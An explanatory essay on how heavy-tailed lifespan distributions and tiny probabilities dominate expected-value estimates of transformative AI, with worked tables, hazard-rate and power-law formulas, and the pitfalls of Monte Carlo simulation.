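# Heavy tails and tiny probabilities in expected-value estimates of transformative AI

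## What is being estimated, and how one chance in a thousand can decide the answer

Expected-value estimates of transformative AI are attempts to quantify what very advanced artificial intelligence would be worth to one person alive today or to humanity as a whole, usually in years of life. The estimator lists possible outcomes, from everyone dying to people living far longer than anyone has so far, assigns each a probability, and averages them, weighted by probability.

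The answers vary widely. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes a remaining life of about 1,400 years if all goes well, a figure he calls conservative. *How much should we value life* (2021), by a web developer, calculates an average of 54,000 years for a thirty-year-old. In *Mourning a life without AI*, Jurkovic puts his own expected lifespan in the billions of years, but also writes that advanced AI will more likely than not kill every human within 20 years. Both statements can be true, because an average can be enormous even when the most likely outcome is an early death.

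### Terms

The term transformative AI comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition would cover AI that took over most medical research and ended death from ageing, but not a better search engine. Karnofsky meant the term to be broader than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and "superintelligence" (AI that far exceeds them), although many people who make these estimates prefer those two terms.

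In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser says most readers imagine too small a change when they see the term. He means a change at least as large as the one that followed the industrial revolution. When he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, that change was much larger than any around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

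A successful transition is the arrival of transformative AI without a catastrophe, so that people alive at the time can benefit. For example, someone who takes medicines developed by AI ten years after the arrival has lived through one. The catastrophe probability, often written p(doom), is the probability that transformative AI kills all or nearly all people.

The expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A coin flip that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £50, though it never pays £50. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. For example, half of all earners make more than the median income. Quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) are years of life multiplied by a weight for how good they are, so ten years at a weight of 0.6 count as six QALYs.

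A hazard rate is the probability of dying per year, given survival so far. At a constant rate of 1% a year, a person lives another 100 years on average. Bostrom calculates his 1,400 years the same way, using the much lower rate of healthy people in their early twenties. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values are likely enough to account for much of the average. Wealth is heavy-tailed because a few people can own more than everyone else in a town combined, whereas heights vary too little for a few very tall people to raise the average much.

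### The inputs of a personal estimate

An estimate for one person depends on six questions. Does transformative AI arrive within the person's lifetime? Does a catastrophe follow? If not, does the person share in the benefits? How long do they then live, and how good is that life? What would they have had otherwise?

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (2023) separates the questions about probability more carefully than most. Its pseudonymous author, who was born in 2001 and lives in the United States, ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random futures and counts how they end. In each future, AGI arrives at a random date, with a median of 2034 taken from the forecasting site Metaculus. Until then, people die at the rates in American actuarial tables. The author estimated the odds that humanity then survives AGI and describes them as relatively pessimistic.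 If humanity survives, it has an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, after an average wait of five years.

The author died before AGI in 10% of the futures and from AGI in 35%. In another 11% the author survived AGI but nobody solved ageing, in 1% the cure came too late, and in 43% the author lived to see it. The 43% is the product of three probabilities: a 90% chance of being alive when AGI arrives, then a 61% chance of surviving it, then a 78% chance of living to see ageing solved.

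The odds depend heavily on the inputs. When the author moved the median arrival to 2056 and started the catastrophe probability at 15%, falling to 1% by 2060, the probability of dying from AGI dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people. The author says the 80% probability of solving ageing was set "without much thinking about it". That figure also has to account for most of the uncertainty about who shares in the benefits, because in the model everyone still alive when ageing is solved has the option of a very long life.

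The simulation doesn't specify how long that life would be, so it cannot yield an expected number of years. The web developer's estimate does include a length. It multiplies a 90% chance of living to see superintelligence by a 60% chance that it turns out well and by 100,000 years, which gives 54,000 years. He had considered figures from a hundred years to a trillion and settled on 100,000 "for now". A reader replied that this input could easily vary by ten orders of magnitude, which made the careful work on the others moot. The developer agreed that he had got lost in the details.

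Estimates of the quality of the added years are just as loose. The developer valued a year after a good transition at $500,000, compared with the customary $200,000 for a year now, while suspecting that it was really worth at least a hundred times as much as a year now. In some of his models, Bostrom assumes that life is twice as good as it is today. A year's value can also be negative, if life is worse than no life at all. A reader of Jurkovic's essay objected that it left out futures in which people live for billions of years in misery.

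The years a person would have lived otherwise are easy to forget. Bostrom sets this baseline at 40 years, the rounded gap between a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. His analogy is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient should compare the operation with the few months they have left without it, not with perfect health. The baseline matters more when the possible reward is smaller, since 40 years is about 3% of 1,400 but two-thirds of 60.

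### A worked example

Suppose a person faces the four outcomes below. The probabilities and the billion-year length are invented; the other two lengths are Bostrom's.

| Outcome | Probability | Further years of life | Contribution to the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death at the transition | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| A normal remaining life | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| A very long life | 24.9% | 1,400 | 348.6 |
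| An extremely long life | 0.1% | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The median is the outcome at which the cumulative probability, counted from worst to best, reaches 50%. Death accounts for the first 45% and the normal life brings the total to 75%, so the median is 40 years. The expected value is the sum of the right-hand column, about 1,000,361 years. The billion-year life contributes 99.96% of that, and all the other outcomes together contribute about 361 years.

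No outcome in the table is close to a million years. The person has a 75% chance of living 40 years or less and a 99.9% chance of living 1,400 or less. A million years is the correct average, but it poorly describes what is likely to happen.

The expected value also depends very little on most of the questions that people argue about. If the chance of death rises from 45% to 60%, with the 15 points taken from the 1,400-year life, the expected value falls by 210 years, or 0.02%. If the longest possible life is ten billion years instead of one billion, the expected value rises to about ten million years. A higher chance of catastrophe would matter more if it also reduced the chance of the billion-year life, but halving that chance only halves the expected value, and guesses about the longest possible life differ by far more than a factor of two.

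Whether the one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-year life changes a decision depends on the alternative. If the alternative is Bostrom's baseline of 40 years, it changes nothing, because the other outcomes alone give 361 expected years. But if a safer course offered 500 years for certain, someone who counts only expected years should take it if they leave out the billion-year life and refuse it if they include it. Even at a probability of one in 2.8 million, the billion-year life would add as many expected years as everything else in the table together. To ignore it safely, one would have to know that its probability is well below that, and it is hard to see what evidence could show this.

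A huge expected value does not always depend on a tiny probability. Jurkovic imagines a button that has a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia lasting billions of years. The expected value is huge because the utopia lasts so long. Even if it lasted only one billion years, pressing the button would give him 150 million years on average. He accepts the arithmetic but says he would be very scared to press it.

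### Three small probabilities

People who dispute these estimates often confuse three probabilities: that a catastrophe happens, that an extremely large value occurs given success, and that one person's action changes the outcome. Any of them may be small while the others are not. In the table, the probability of catastrophe is 45%. A life is longer than normal in 25% of cases, and one in 250 of those is the billion-year life. The table does not include the effect of a person's own action.

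In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) distinguishes the chance of catastrophe from the chance of preventing it. A "Pascal's mugging" is a demand for a small, certain payment in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. In Thornley's story, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to pay him, because the chance that he can do what he promises is negligible. Similarly, a high p(doom) does not by itself show that a given person's work on AI safety will achieve anything.

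Thornley then argues that the chance of making a difference is high enough, because most of his readers are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company, but he gives no figure for that chance. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* gives the guess that a person who works on AI safety can lower the probability of catastrophe by at least a few "microdooms", or millionths. One microdoom corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. A commenter on Thornley's post added that the answer also depends on who is acting, because a government or the world as a whole can plausibly do a great deal about a risk that any one citizen can barely affect.

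People often act on chances of around one in a million. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, points out that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, yet passengers are glad that pilots train for it. He would reserve the worry about Pascal's mugging for much smaller probabilities, such as one in ten billion. He also concedes that the size of a probability depends on how broadly one defines the action. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries an injury risk of about eight in a million, but the risk is considerable if one does it every day for a lifetime.

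An estimate that includes both the chance of an extreme value and the chance of making a difference multiplies the two. Suppose the person in the table could shift a one-in-a-million probability from death to the longer lives, split between 1,400 and a billion years as before. That would add about four years to their expected lifespan. If every longer life lasted 1,400 years, the same effort would add about twelve hours.

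### Who uses these estimates

Some people use these estimates to decide which risks to take in their own lives. *How much should we value life* considers how careful to be about Covid, whether to sign up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and whether to drive. It calculates that if a life is worth $10 billion, the danger of driving costs about $2.50 a mile. *Prudential implications of the Most Important Century*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that extra years of ordinary life are immensely valuable because they raise the chance of being alive when radical life extension arrives.

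Others apply the same calculations to the timing of AI development. Bostrom asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people now alive, given that waiting makes the launch safer but about 170,000 of them die every day. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* addresses a similar question. Its author was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that it would be rational for actors who care only about their own survival to accept a higher one.

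The third use is setting priorities for research and giving, where the stake is usually humanity's future rather than one person's lifespan. Karnofsky announced in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Muehlhauser recalls that the organisation put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, so its reasoning did not rest on a tiny chance that such AI would arrive.

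## How long a person might live after a successful transition

The length of life after a successful transition has less evidence behind it than any other input to a personal estimate. Some people choose the number of years directly, as the web developer did with his 100,000. Others choose a hazard rate and calculate the years from it, which at least makes the assumptions visible.

### From a yearly risk to a lifespan

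If the hazard rate is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Similarly, a die lands on six one time in six, so it takes six throws on average to get a six. A person with a constant hazard rate m has a probability of e^(−mt) of being alive after t years, and integrating that probability over all future time gives a life expectancy of 1/m.

Bostrom starts from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. He uses 0.07%. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives 1,429, which he rounds to 1,400 years. The two ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years, so the exact rate matters much less than the assumption that it never rises. Under that assumption, a person aged 900 is as likely to survive the next year as one aged 22. Today, the death rate doubles about every ten years after the age of 35, according to *Predictive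 implications of Gompertz's law* (Richmond and Roehner, 2015).

The 1,400 years are an average. Half of all people would die within about 970 years, and one in twenty would live more than 4,200.

Bostrom calls the figure conservative for two reasons. First, most deaths among people in their early twenties have external causes such as accidents, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent many of these, as well as deaths from infections and suicidal depression. Halving the hazard rate would double the lifespan. Second, he leaves out mind uploading, or running a person's mind on a computer with periodic backups. But the figure assumes that medicine can end ageing, so it is conservative only about life after that point. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

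### The range of figures

At the low end, Bostrom also considers a remaining life of 60 years, 20 more than his baseline, in case the underlying processes of ageing somehow continue. People might spend some of those extra years in poor health. Life expectancy in the United States rose by 4.5 years for men and 2.4 for women between 1990 and 2016, but according to *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (2026), men spent about a quarter of their added years in poor health and women about a third.

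Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggests a lifespan of 150 years in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so he considers another doubling in line with the trend. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and that the next would require slowing ageing. At Davos in January 2025 he called such a doubling "not at all crazy" (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*).

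For a thirty-year-old, a lifespan of 150 leaves 120 more years, less than a tenth of Bostrom's figure. Amodei adds that people who live that long may reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends their lives faster than they age. They could then live as long as they want, although he says there is no guarantee that biology allows it. An estimate could therefore use 120 years or many thousands, depending on how it treats this possibility, which Amodei mentions in one sentence.

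The next estimate is Bostrom's 1,400 years, which assumes that ageing is gone but accidents are as common as they are now. Much longer lives would require a much safer world. To live a million years on average, a person's total risk of dying would have to be one in a million per year. *How much should we value life* gives the death rate on American roads as about one per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, driving 100 miles a year would by itself carry a one-in-a-million risk.

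Backups could make such a low rate possible, because a person who had a fatal accident would lose only the time since their last copy. Suppose someone has three copies of their mind, each with a 1% chance of destruction every year, and replaces any that are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three in one year is one in a million, so the person lives a million years on average. This assumes that a restored copy is still the same person, which philosophers dispute.

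The largest figures come from physics. The web developer considered a lifespan of 10 billion years, more than twice the age of the Earth, and one of his readers suggested that 100 trillion years was physically plausible. These figures are upper limits on how long anyone could live, and they are not evidence that a person's yearly risk of death could fall to one in 10 billion or below.

### Evidence on biological limits

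The oldest person on record, Jeanne Calment, lived to 122. Researchers disagree about whether there is a maximum age. Richmond and Roehner found that the death rate keeps doubling past the age of 100. There are too few survivors beyond 106 to check whether this continues, but if it did, the rate would reach 100% at about 120. *Human life is unlimited* (2017) instead uses a constant hazard rate for people over 110, so no age is impossible, but few people live long past 110. It also shows that ignoring how researchers sampled the deaths can produce a false limit, such as a maximum of 116 years in Japanese records.

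A reply, *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018), argues that the lack of any age that is impossible to reach is mathematically interesting but of little practical use. It proposes an "effective limit" instead, which is the age beyond which survival is extremely unlikely, with "extremely unlikely" explicitly defined. The idea also works for very long lives. Under Bostrom's constant hazard rate, any lifespan is possible, but the chance of living more than about 19,300 further years is one in a million.

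Recent data suggest that medicine has done much more to prevent early deaths than to slow ageing. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) analysed life tables for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. Death rates differ widely between populations at younger ages but converge in old age. In industrialised countries with good records, they converge at 95 to 100 years, the same range estimated more than three decades ago.

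Gains in life expectancy are also slowing. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (2025) finds that life expectancy in the leading countries rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, and forecasts an increase 37% to 52% smaller for people born between 1939 and 2000. Even if future improvements in mortality were twice as large as forecast, life expectancy would rise by only 0.32 years per birth year, because so few young people die today that there is little left to gain at those ages.

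Forecasts of this kind have been wrong before. According to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (2026), many people in the 1960s thought mortality could hardly fall further, just before great advances against heart disease. Life expectancy is still improving in parts of Spain, northern Italy and Switzerland. These trends occurred under medicine without transformative AI, so they are better evidence about the 40-year baseline than about life after a transition.

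Evidence from animals gives some support to the longer figures. Silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, according to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy-Five* (2025). Amodei cites drugs that extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%. *Natural killer cell-based senotherapy* (2026) notes that turtles and naked mole-rats do not show the usual rise in the risk of death with age. This suggests that ageing is not inevitable in every species, but it does not show that anyone can eliminate it in humans.

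*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (2026) estimates how long people would live if somatic mutations were the only remaining cause of ageing. These are changes to DNA that build up in the body's cells over a lifetime. With deaths from all other causes held at the rate of today's thirty-year-olds, the median lifespan comes to 146 to 194 years, about twice the present 79. The model assumes that doctors do not transplant organs or tissue and cannot slow the build-up of mutations, so anyone who expects superintelligent medicine to do either will not accept the limit. In this model, most of the difference between living 150 years and living 1,400 depends on replacing or repairing mutated cells.

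One proposed treatment is cellular reprogramming, which returns adult cells to an earlier state of development. *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* (2025), co-written by a specialist in cancer cell biology, expresses doubt that it could stop ageing without serious side effects.

The claim that AI will overcome these obstacles is still a forecast. Amodei guesses that it could speed up major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and he says his list of likely medical advances follows no rigorous method. He offers AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, as a proof of principle, though he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. He also notes that ageing takes decades, so a trial that waits for people to die is very slow. Researchers would need reliable biological measures of ageing to test treatments faster.

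### When nobody knows the hazard rate

Suppose the hazard rate after a transition is equally likely to be 1 in 1,400 or 1 in a million per year. The expected lifespan is the average of 1,400 and 1 million years, which is 500,700 years. Averaging the two hazard rates first and then dividing 1 by the result gives only about 2,800 years. That method is wrong because the person will live in only one of the two worlds, so the danger in one doesn't shorten life in the other. The median lifespan is about 7,000 years, because by then almost everyone in the more dangerous world has died and almost everyone in the safer one is still alive.

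Survival is also evidence that a person is in the safer world. Someone still alive after 10,000 years can be more than 99.9% sure of it. Their estimate of the annual risk of death has fallen from 1 in 2,800 to nearly 1 in a million, although the risk itself has not changed.

The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have lasted a long time to last longer still. A book that has been in print for 40 years, for example, may be likely to stay in print for another 40. In *The Lindy Effect*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2023) shows that the effect can arise even if the hazard rate is constant, as long as nobody knows which of many possible rates is the true one.

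Let the hazard rate m be equally likely to take any value between 0 and some maximum K. The chance of surviving t years is the average of e^(−mt) over all those values:

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt)

For large t, the exponential term becomes negligible, leaving 1/(Kt). This is a power-law tail, meaning that the chance of surviving to time t is inversely proportional to a power of t. Here that power is 1, so living twice as long is half as likely. If K is 1 in 1,400, a person has one chance in a thousand of living past 1.4 million years and one in a million of living past 1.4 billion. If the hazard rate were known to be 1 in 2,800, the average of its possible values, the chance of reaching even 1.4 million years would be e^(−500), which is effectively zero.

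The average lifespan is the sum of S(t) over all future years. With this tail, the years from 1.4 million to 14 million add about 3,200 years to the average, and so does every later tenfold stretch. Since there is no last stretch, the average is infinite, even though everyone dies eventually.

In general, the average lifespan is the average of 1/m, so it depends heavily on how much probability lies near a hazard rate of zero. Dorsch, in a blog post also called *The Lindy Effect*, describes uncertainty about the hazard rate with a gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. The average hazard rate is then α/β, and the chance of surviving t years is (β/(β + t))^α. The average lifespan is β/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. If the average hazard rate is 1 in 1,400, a shape of 2 gives an average lifespan of 2,800 years. A shape of 1.01 gives about 141,000 years and a shape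 of 1 gives infinity, but nobody could know the shape precisely enough to choose between these two.

Ruling out hazard rates below a certain level makes the average lifespan finite, but it still depends on how probability is distributed over the remaining rates. Suppose the rate lies between 1 in a billion and 1 in 1,400. If every value in that range is equally likely, the average lifespan is about 18,900 years. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that a rate near 1 in 100 million is as plausible as a rate near 1 in 10,000, the average is about 74 million years. Both assumptions are common ways of expressing ignorance, yet the second gives an average almost 4,000 times as long.

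Uncertainty about the hazard rate does not by itself justify an infinite average lifespan. Ord points out that the power-law tail lasts only if the hazard rate can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the rate has a minimum above zero, however small, the chance of survival eventually falls exponentially. If the rate grows as a power of time and all values of its scale up to a maximum are equally likely, the tail is thin enough for the average to be finite. If it grows exponentially, as it does in old age today, the Lindy effect disappears. Ord also warns that an infinite average depends entirely on lifespans far longer than any in the data, which some unknown process may rule out. The median is much less sensitive to such a cutoff.

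The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same kind of tail by assuming complete ignorance about how long a thing lasts. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the result by applying it to the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gave the journal a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than another 1,107 years and a one-in-twenty chance of lasting more than another 2,337. The paper says that believing these odds requires a great deal of faith in human institutions. A person's life after a transition would also depend on institutions, for medical care and for the computers that hold any backups.

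### Whether the danger stays constant

A recurring danger shortens a long life far more than a single danger of the same size, especially for someone who is otherwise very safe. If AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone at the transition and poses no danger afterwards, average lifespan falls by a fifth, from 1,400 years to 1,120 or from a million to 800,000. If the 20% risk recurs every century, the 1,400-year average falls to about 340 years and the million-year average to about 450.

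There is a reasonable argument that the danger from AI comes only once. An AI system able to kill everyone either does so early or has goals that make people safe. If its goals are good, it has reason to keep them, because changing them would make it less likely to achieve what it now wants. But the system may build more advanced successors, each of which could also go wrong. The original system may also behave well for centuries and then fail in a situation unlike any it has met, or an error in its design may take a long time to show. A one-time danger would justify a one-off reduction in the chance of reaching the long life, while the possibility of these later failures would justify a higher hazard rate during it.

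There are recurring dangers besides AI. *How much should we value life* mentions that the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. Adding this to Bostrom's hazard rate reduces a life expectancy of 1,400 years to about 580, and would reduce one of a million years to 999.

Such a danger may also grow. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) models a world in which N people or groups each have a yearly probability P of ending civilisation. Civilisation then survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ny). With a thousand such groups and a probability of one in a million each, it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a growing number of groups. Growth of 1% a year cuts a median survival of 600 years to about 190. The hazard rate then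 rises exponentially, so uncertainty about its size would no longer produce a power-law tail. Bostrom, however, expects aligned superintelligence to help prevent wars and counter new bioweapons, which might shrink the danger instead.

The death rate of today's twenty-year-olds does not reflect these risks, because no nuclear war or collapse of civilisation occurred in the years it covers. Shared disasters also weaken the argument from backups. If the person with three copies faces a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an event that destroys all three, their life expectancy falls from a million years to about 9,900. Adding a hundred copies exposed to the same event would barely increase that figure.

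People might also choose to stop living, which would protect them in a bad future. The web developer assumes that a person who found life after the singularity unbearable would end it, so he puts the lifespan in a dystopia at about 100 years. The same choice would limit lifespans in a good future. Even if only one person in 10,000 chose to die each year, life expectancy could not exceed 10,000 years.

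Nobody knows how many people would choose to die. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote in 2014 that he hoped to die at 75 because he expected later years to be a burden. Bostrom replies to such views that the trouble with old age is illness and decline, which successful AI would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. When researchers asked the survivors again a year later, they were willing to give up even less. The study is good evidence that very old people want to live another year, but it cannot show whether anyone would want to keep living after ten thousand years.

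### How to state the figure

Giving a single lifespan hides all of these assumptions. It is clearer to list several possible hazard rates, give a probability and a reason for each, and set an upper limit. The table does this for a thirty-year-old who has lived through a successful transition, using invented probabilities. The first two rows give lifespans instead of hazard rates because the hazard rate is not constant while people still age.

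| Case | Average further years | Probability | Contribution to the average | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine improves but ageing continues | 60 | 30% | 18 | Bostrom's low case |
| Medicine slows ageing | 120 | 25% | 30 | Amodei's lifespan of 150 |
| Ageing ends, accidents remain | 1,400 | 30% | 420 | Death rate of healthy people in their early twenties |
| Accidents are rare, shared disasters remain | 10,000 | 14% | 1,400 | Shared risk of 1 in 10,000 a year |
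| Backups, and almost no shared disasters | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | Total risk of one in a million a year |

The average is 11,868 years, and the last row accounts for 84% of it. If lifespans are capped at L years, the average for a constant hazard rate m becomes (1 − e^(−mL))/m. With a cap of 100,000 years, the last row contributes about 950 years instead of 10,000, and the overall average falls to about 2,800.

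The limit also needs a reason. One possible argument for 100,000 years is that no human institution has lasted a tenth as long, so nobody can say what the risks would be after that. Choosing 100 trillion years requires explaining why the yearly risk would stay at one in a million or less for longer than the Earth has existed.

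## Why rare extreme values dominate an expected value

Whether long lives dominate an average depends on how quickly their probability falls as their length increases. If a life ten times as long is a hundred times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the average. If it is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much. If that pattern continues, a life a hundred times as long is twenty-five times less likely and adds four times as much.

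The economist Martin Weitzman described a similar problem in climate economics, where expected damage depends on whether the probability of extreme warming falls faster than the damage grows. Evidence about ordinary outcomes does little to settle this. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) compares two distributions for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. One is a normal distribution, which puts the probability of warming of 10°C or more at seven in ten million. The other is a power law, which puts it at 1.4%, or 20,000 times as high.

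The whole distribution of lifespans after a successful transition to transformative AI is an assumption, because nobody has lived through one. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure the warming so far. The shape of the assumed distribution can affect the expected value more than its median does.

### Three distributions and their averages

A lognormal distribution is one whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. It tends to result from multiplying many independent uncertain numbers. If four inputs are each uncertain by one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by two orders of magnitude. The mean is

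mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Suppose the median lifespan is 1,400 years and the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude. Then σ is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6, and exp(σ²/2) is about 40,000, so the mean is about 56 million years.

Around two-thirds of people would live between 14 and 140,000 years, and only about 1% would reach the mean. Half of the mean comes from the roughly two in a million people who would live longer than 2.3 trillion years, more than 160 times the age of the universe.

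Because the formula squares σ, the mean is extremely sensitive to the estimator's uncertainty. With a median of 1,400 years, the mean is about 19,800 years if the standard deviation is one order of magnitude, and 32 trillion years if it is three. Someone who becomes less sure of their estimate, but no more hopeful about the typical case, therefore ends up with a far higher mean. This is one reason to distrust a huge mean that comes from a wide distribution.

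A log-uniform distribution makes every order of magnitude between two limits equally likely. If the lower limit is L and the upper limit is U, then

mean = (U − L) / ln(U/L)

Because the logarithm changes slowly, the mean is nearly proportional to the upper limit. For lifespans between 100 and a million years, the mean is about 109,000 years. If the upper limit is a billion years, the mean is 62 million, and half of it comes from lifespans longer than 500 million years, which are not especially improbable, at 4.3%. The estimate is weak because the mean follows almost directly from the upper limit, which the estimator often chooses with little evidence.

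The power-law tail from the previous section had an exponent of 1, so living twice as long was half as likely. In general, if the shortest possible life is L years and the exponent is α, the chance of living longer than t years is (L/t)^α. The mean is αL/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1, and infinite otherwise. With a median of 1,400 years, an exponent of 2 gives a mean of about 2,000 years, and an exponent of 1.1 gives about 8,200.

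The threshold is at 1 because each tenfold stretch of lifespans contributes 10^(1 − α) times as much to the mean as the one before, where α is the exponent. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink and add up to a finite total. At 1 they are all equal, and below 1 they grow, so in both cases the mean is infinite. An upper limit on lifespans makes the mean finite, but for exponents below 1 the mean grows roughly in proportion to the limit raised to the power 1 − α. At an exponent of 0.5, for example, a limit 100 times as high gives a mean about ten times as high.

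Economists disagree about which of these tails to call "fat". Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, counts the lognormal as fat-tailed. Conte and Kelly (2021), in a review of environmental economics, use "fat" only for tails that fall as slowly as a power law, and call the lognormal "heavy-tailed". Whether a tail is fat in this narrower sense is a poor guide to how large an estimate will be. A power law with an exponent of 1 and a median of 1,400 years has an infinite mean, but if nobody can live more than a billion years, the mean is only about 10,600 years. The lognormal above has a finite mean, and under the same limit its mean is still 4.3 million years.

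### Why simulations miss the tail

Many people calculate these estimates with Monte Carlo simulations instead of formulas. Guesstimate, an online tool for such simulations, draws 5,000 samples per expression, which is enough "for most estimates" according to its *Monte Carlo Simulations*.

A simulation with 5,000 samples is too small to reliably estimate the mean of the lognormal lifespan. The longest lives, which account for half of the mean, have a total probability of about two in a million, so 99 out of 100 runs of that size contain none of them. In half of all runs, the longest life is under 26 billion years, and the average across those runs is about 9 million years, a sixth of the true mean. The average within a run can look stable because it barely changes until the next enormous value appears. The simulation would need about 160 billion samples to bring the standard error down to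 10% of the mean.

A user who repeated the run several times would probably notice something wrong, because the averages would often differ several-fold. But repetition does not always reveal the error. If the chance of a billion-year life in the first section's worked example is reduced to one in 2.8 million, that outcome supplies half of an expected value of about 720 years. A run of 5,000 samples then has less than a 0.2% chance of including a billion-year life. Nearly every run therefore gives an average close to 361 years, about half the correct value, and the runs typically differ by only about ten years.

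Simulation works well for medians and for probabilities that are not tiny. The simulation in the first section estimated its author's chance of dying from AGI at 35% by counting how often that happened, so a few thousand simulated futures were plenty. For the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution, it is better to use a formula where one exists, or to calculate the contribution of the extreme outcomes separately. Weitzman argues that a climate simulation must go "very deep" into the tail before anyone should trust its estimates of costs and benefits.

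### What a known maximum can do

Historical records can mislead in the same way as a short simulation. If the worst wars are rare enough, the wars that have happened will probably include too few of them, and the average death toll will be too low.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts since the first century that each killed more than 3,000 people. They scaled the death tolls to today's population and fitted a power law to the largest ones. The exponent was about 0.63, which implies an infinite mean. But the true mean must be finite, because no war can kill more people than are alive.

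The limit can't be determined from the data alone. No conflict in the records killed more than 19% of the world's population, and well below the limit, a tail that ends there looks the same as one that goes on forever. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which applies the method to pandemics, points out that it is impossible to distinguish the two with any statistical model. The limit has to come from outside knowledge, in this case the number of people alive.

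Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, explain how to combine the two. If L is the smallest death toll in the analysis and H is the limit, they replace each toll Y with

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The rescaling hardly changes the death tolls of ordinary wars, but it stretches values near the limit and maps the limit itself to infinity. With a limit of 7.2 billion deaths, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become 73.4 million, while 3.6 billion deaths would become 5 billion. The method then fits a power law to the stretched values, which have no upper limit, and converts the result back to calculate the "shadow mean".

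For conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people, scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, compared with an observed mean of 17.7 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the observed one. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) estimates that the true mean is at least three times the observed one. Errors in individual records make little difference. Cirillo and Taleb removed up to 10% of the larger conflicts at random, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that the fitted power law still had an infinite mean in more than 99% of cases.

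How the limit is imposed also affects the result. One alternative to the smooth method is to cut the power law off at the limit and spread the leftover probability over the remaining values, which gives a higher mean, especially for exponents below 1. Another is to count every value above the limit as equal to the limit.

*Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how far a fitted tail should be extended. It uses yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, adjusted for gaps in the records. The deadliest 22% of years account for 76% of the expected deaths, so the average depends heavily on bad years here too. But the 111 types of distribution it fits to the deadliest tenth of the years give yearly extinction probabilities ranging from zero to about 5%, even without the most extreme fits. At 5% a year, humanity would almost certainly not have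 survived those six centuries.

The author then fitted power laws to smaller and smaller parts of the tail. The estimated yearly probability of extinction was about one in 8,000 when the fit used almost half of the years, and about nine in a trillion when it used only the 32 worst years. The author prefers the lower figure because the tail falls more steeply among the worst years, as one would expect if deaths cannot exceed the population.

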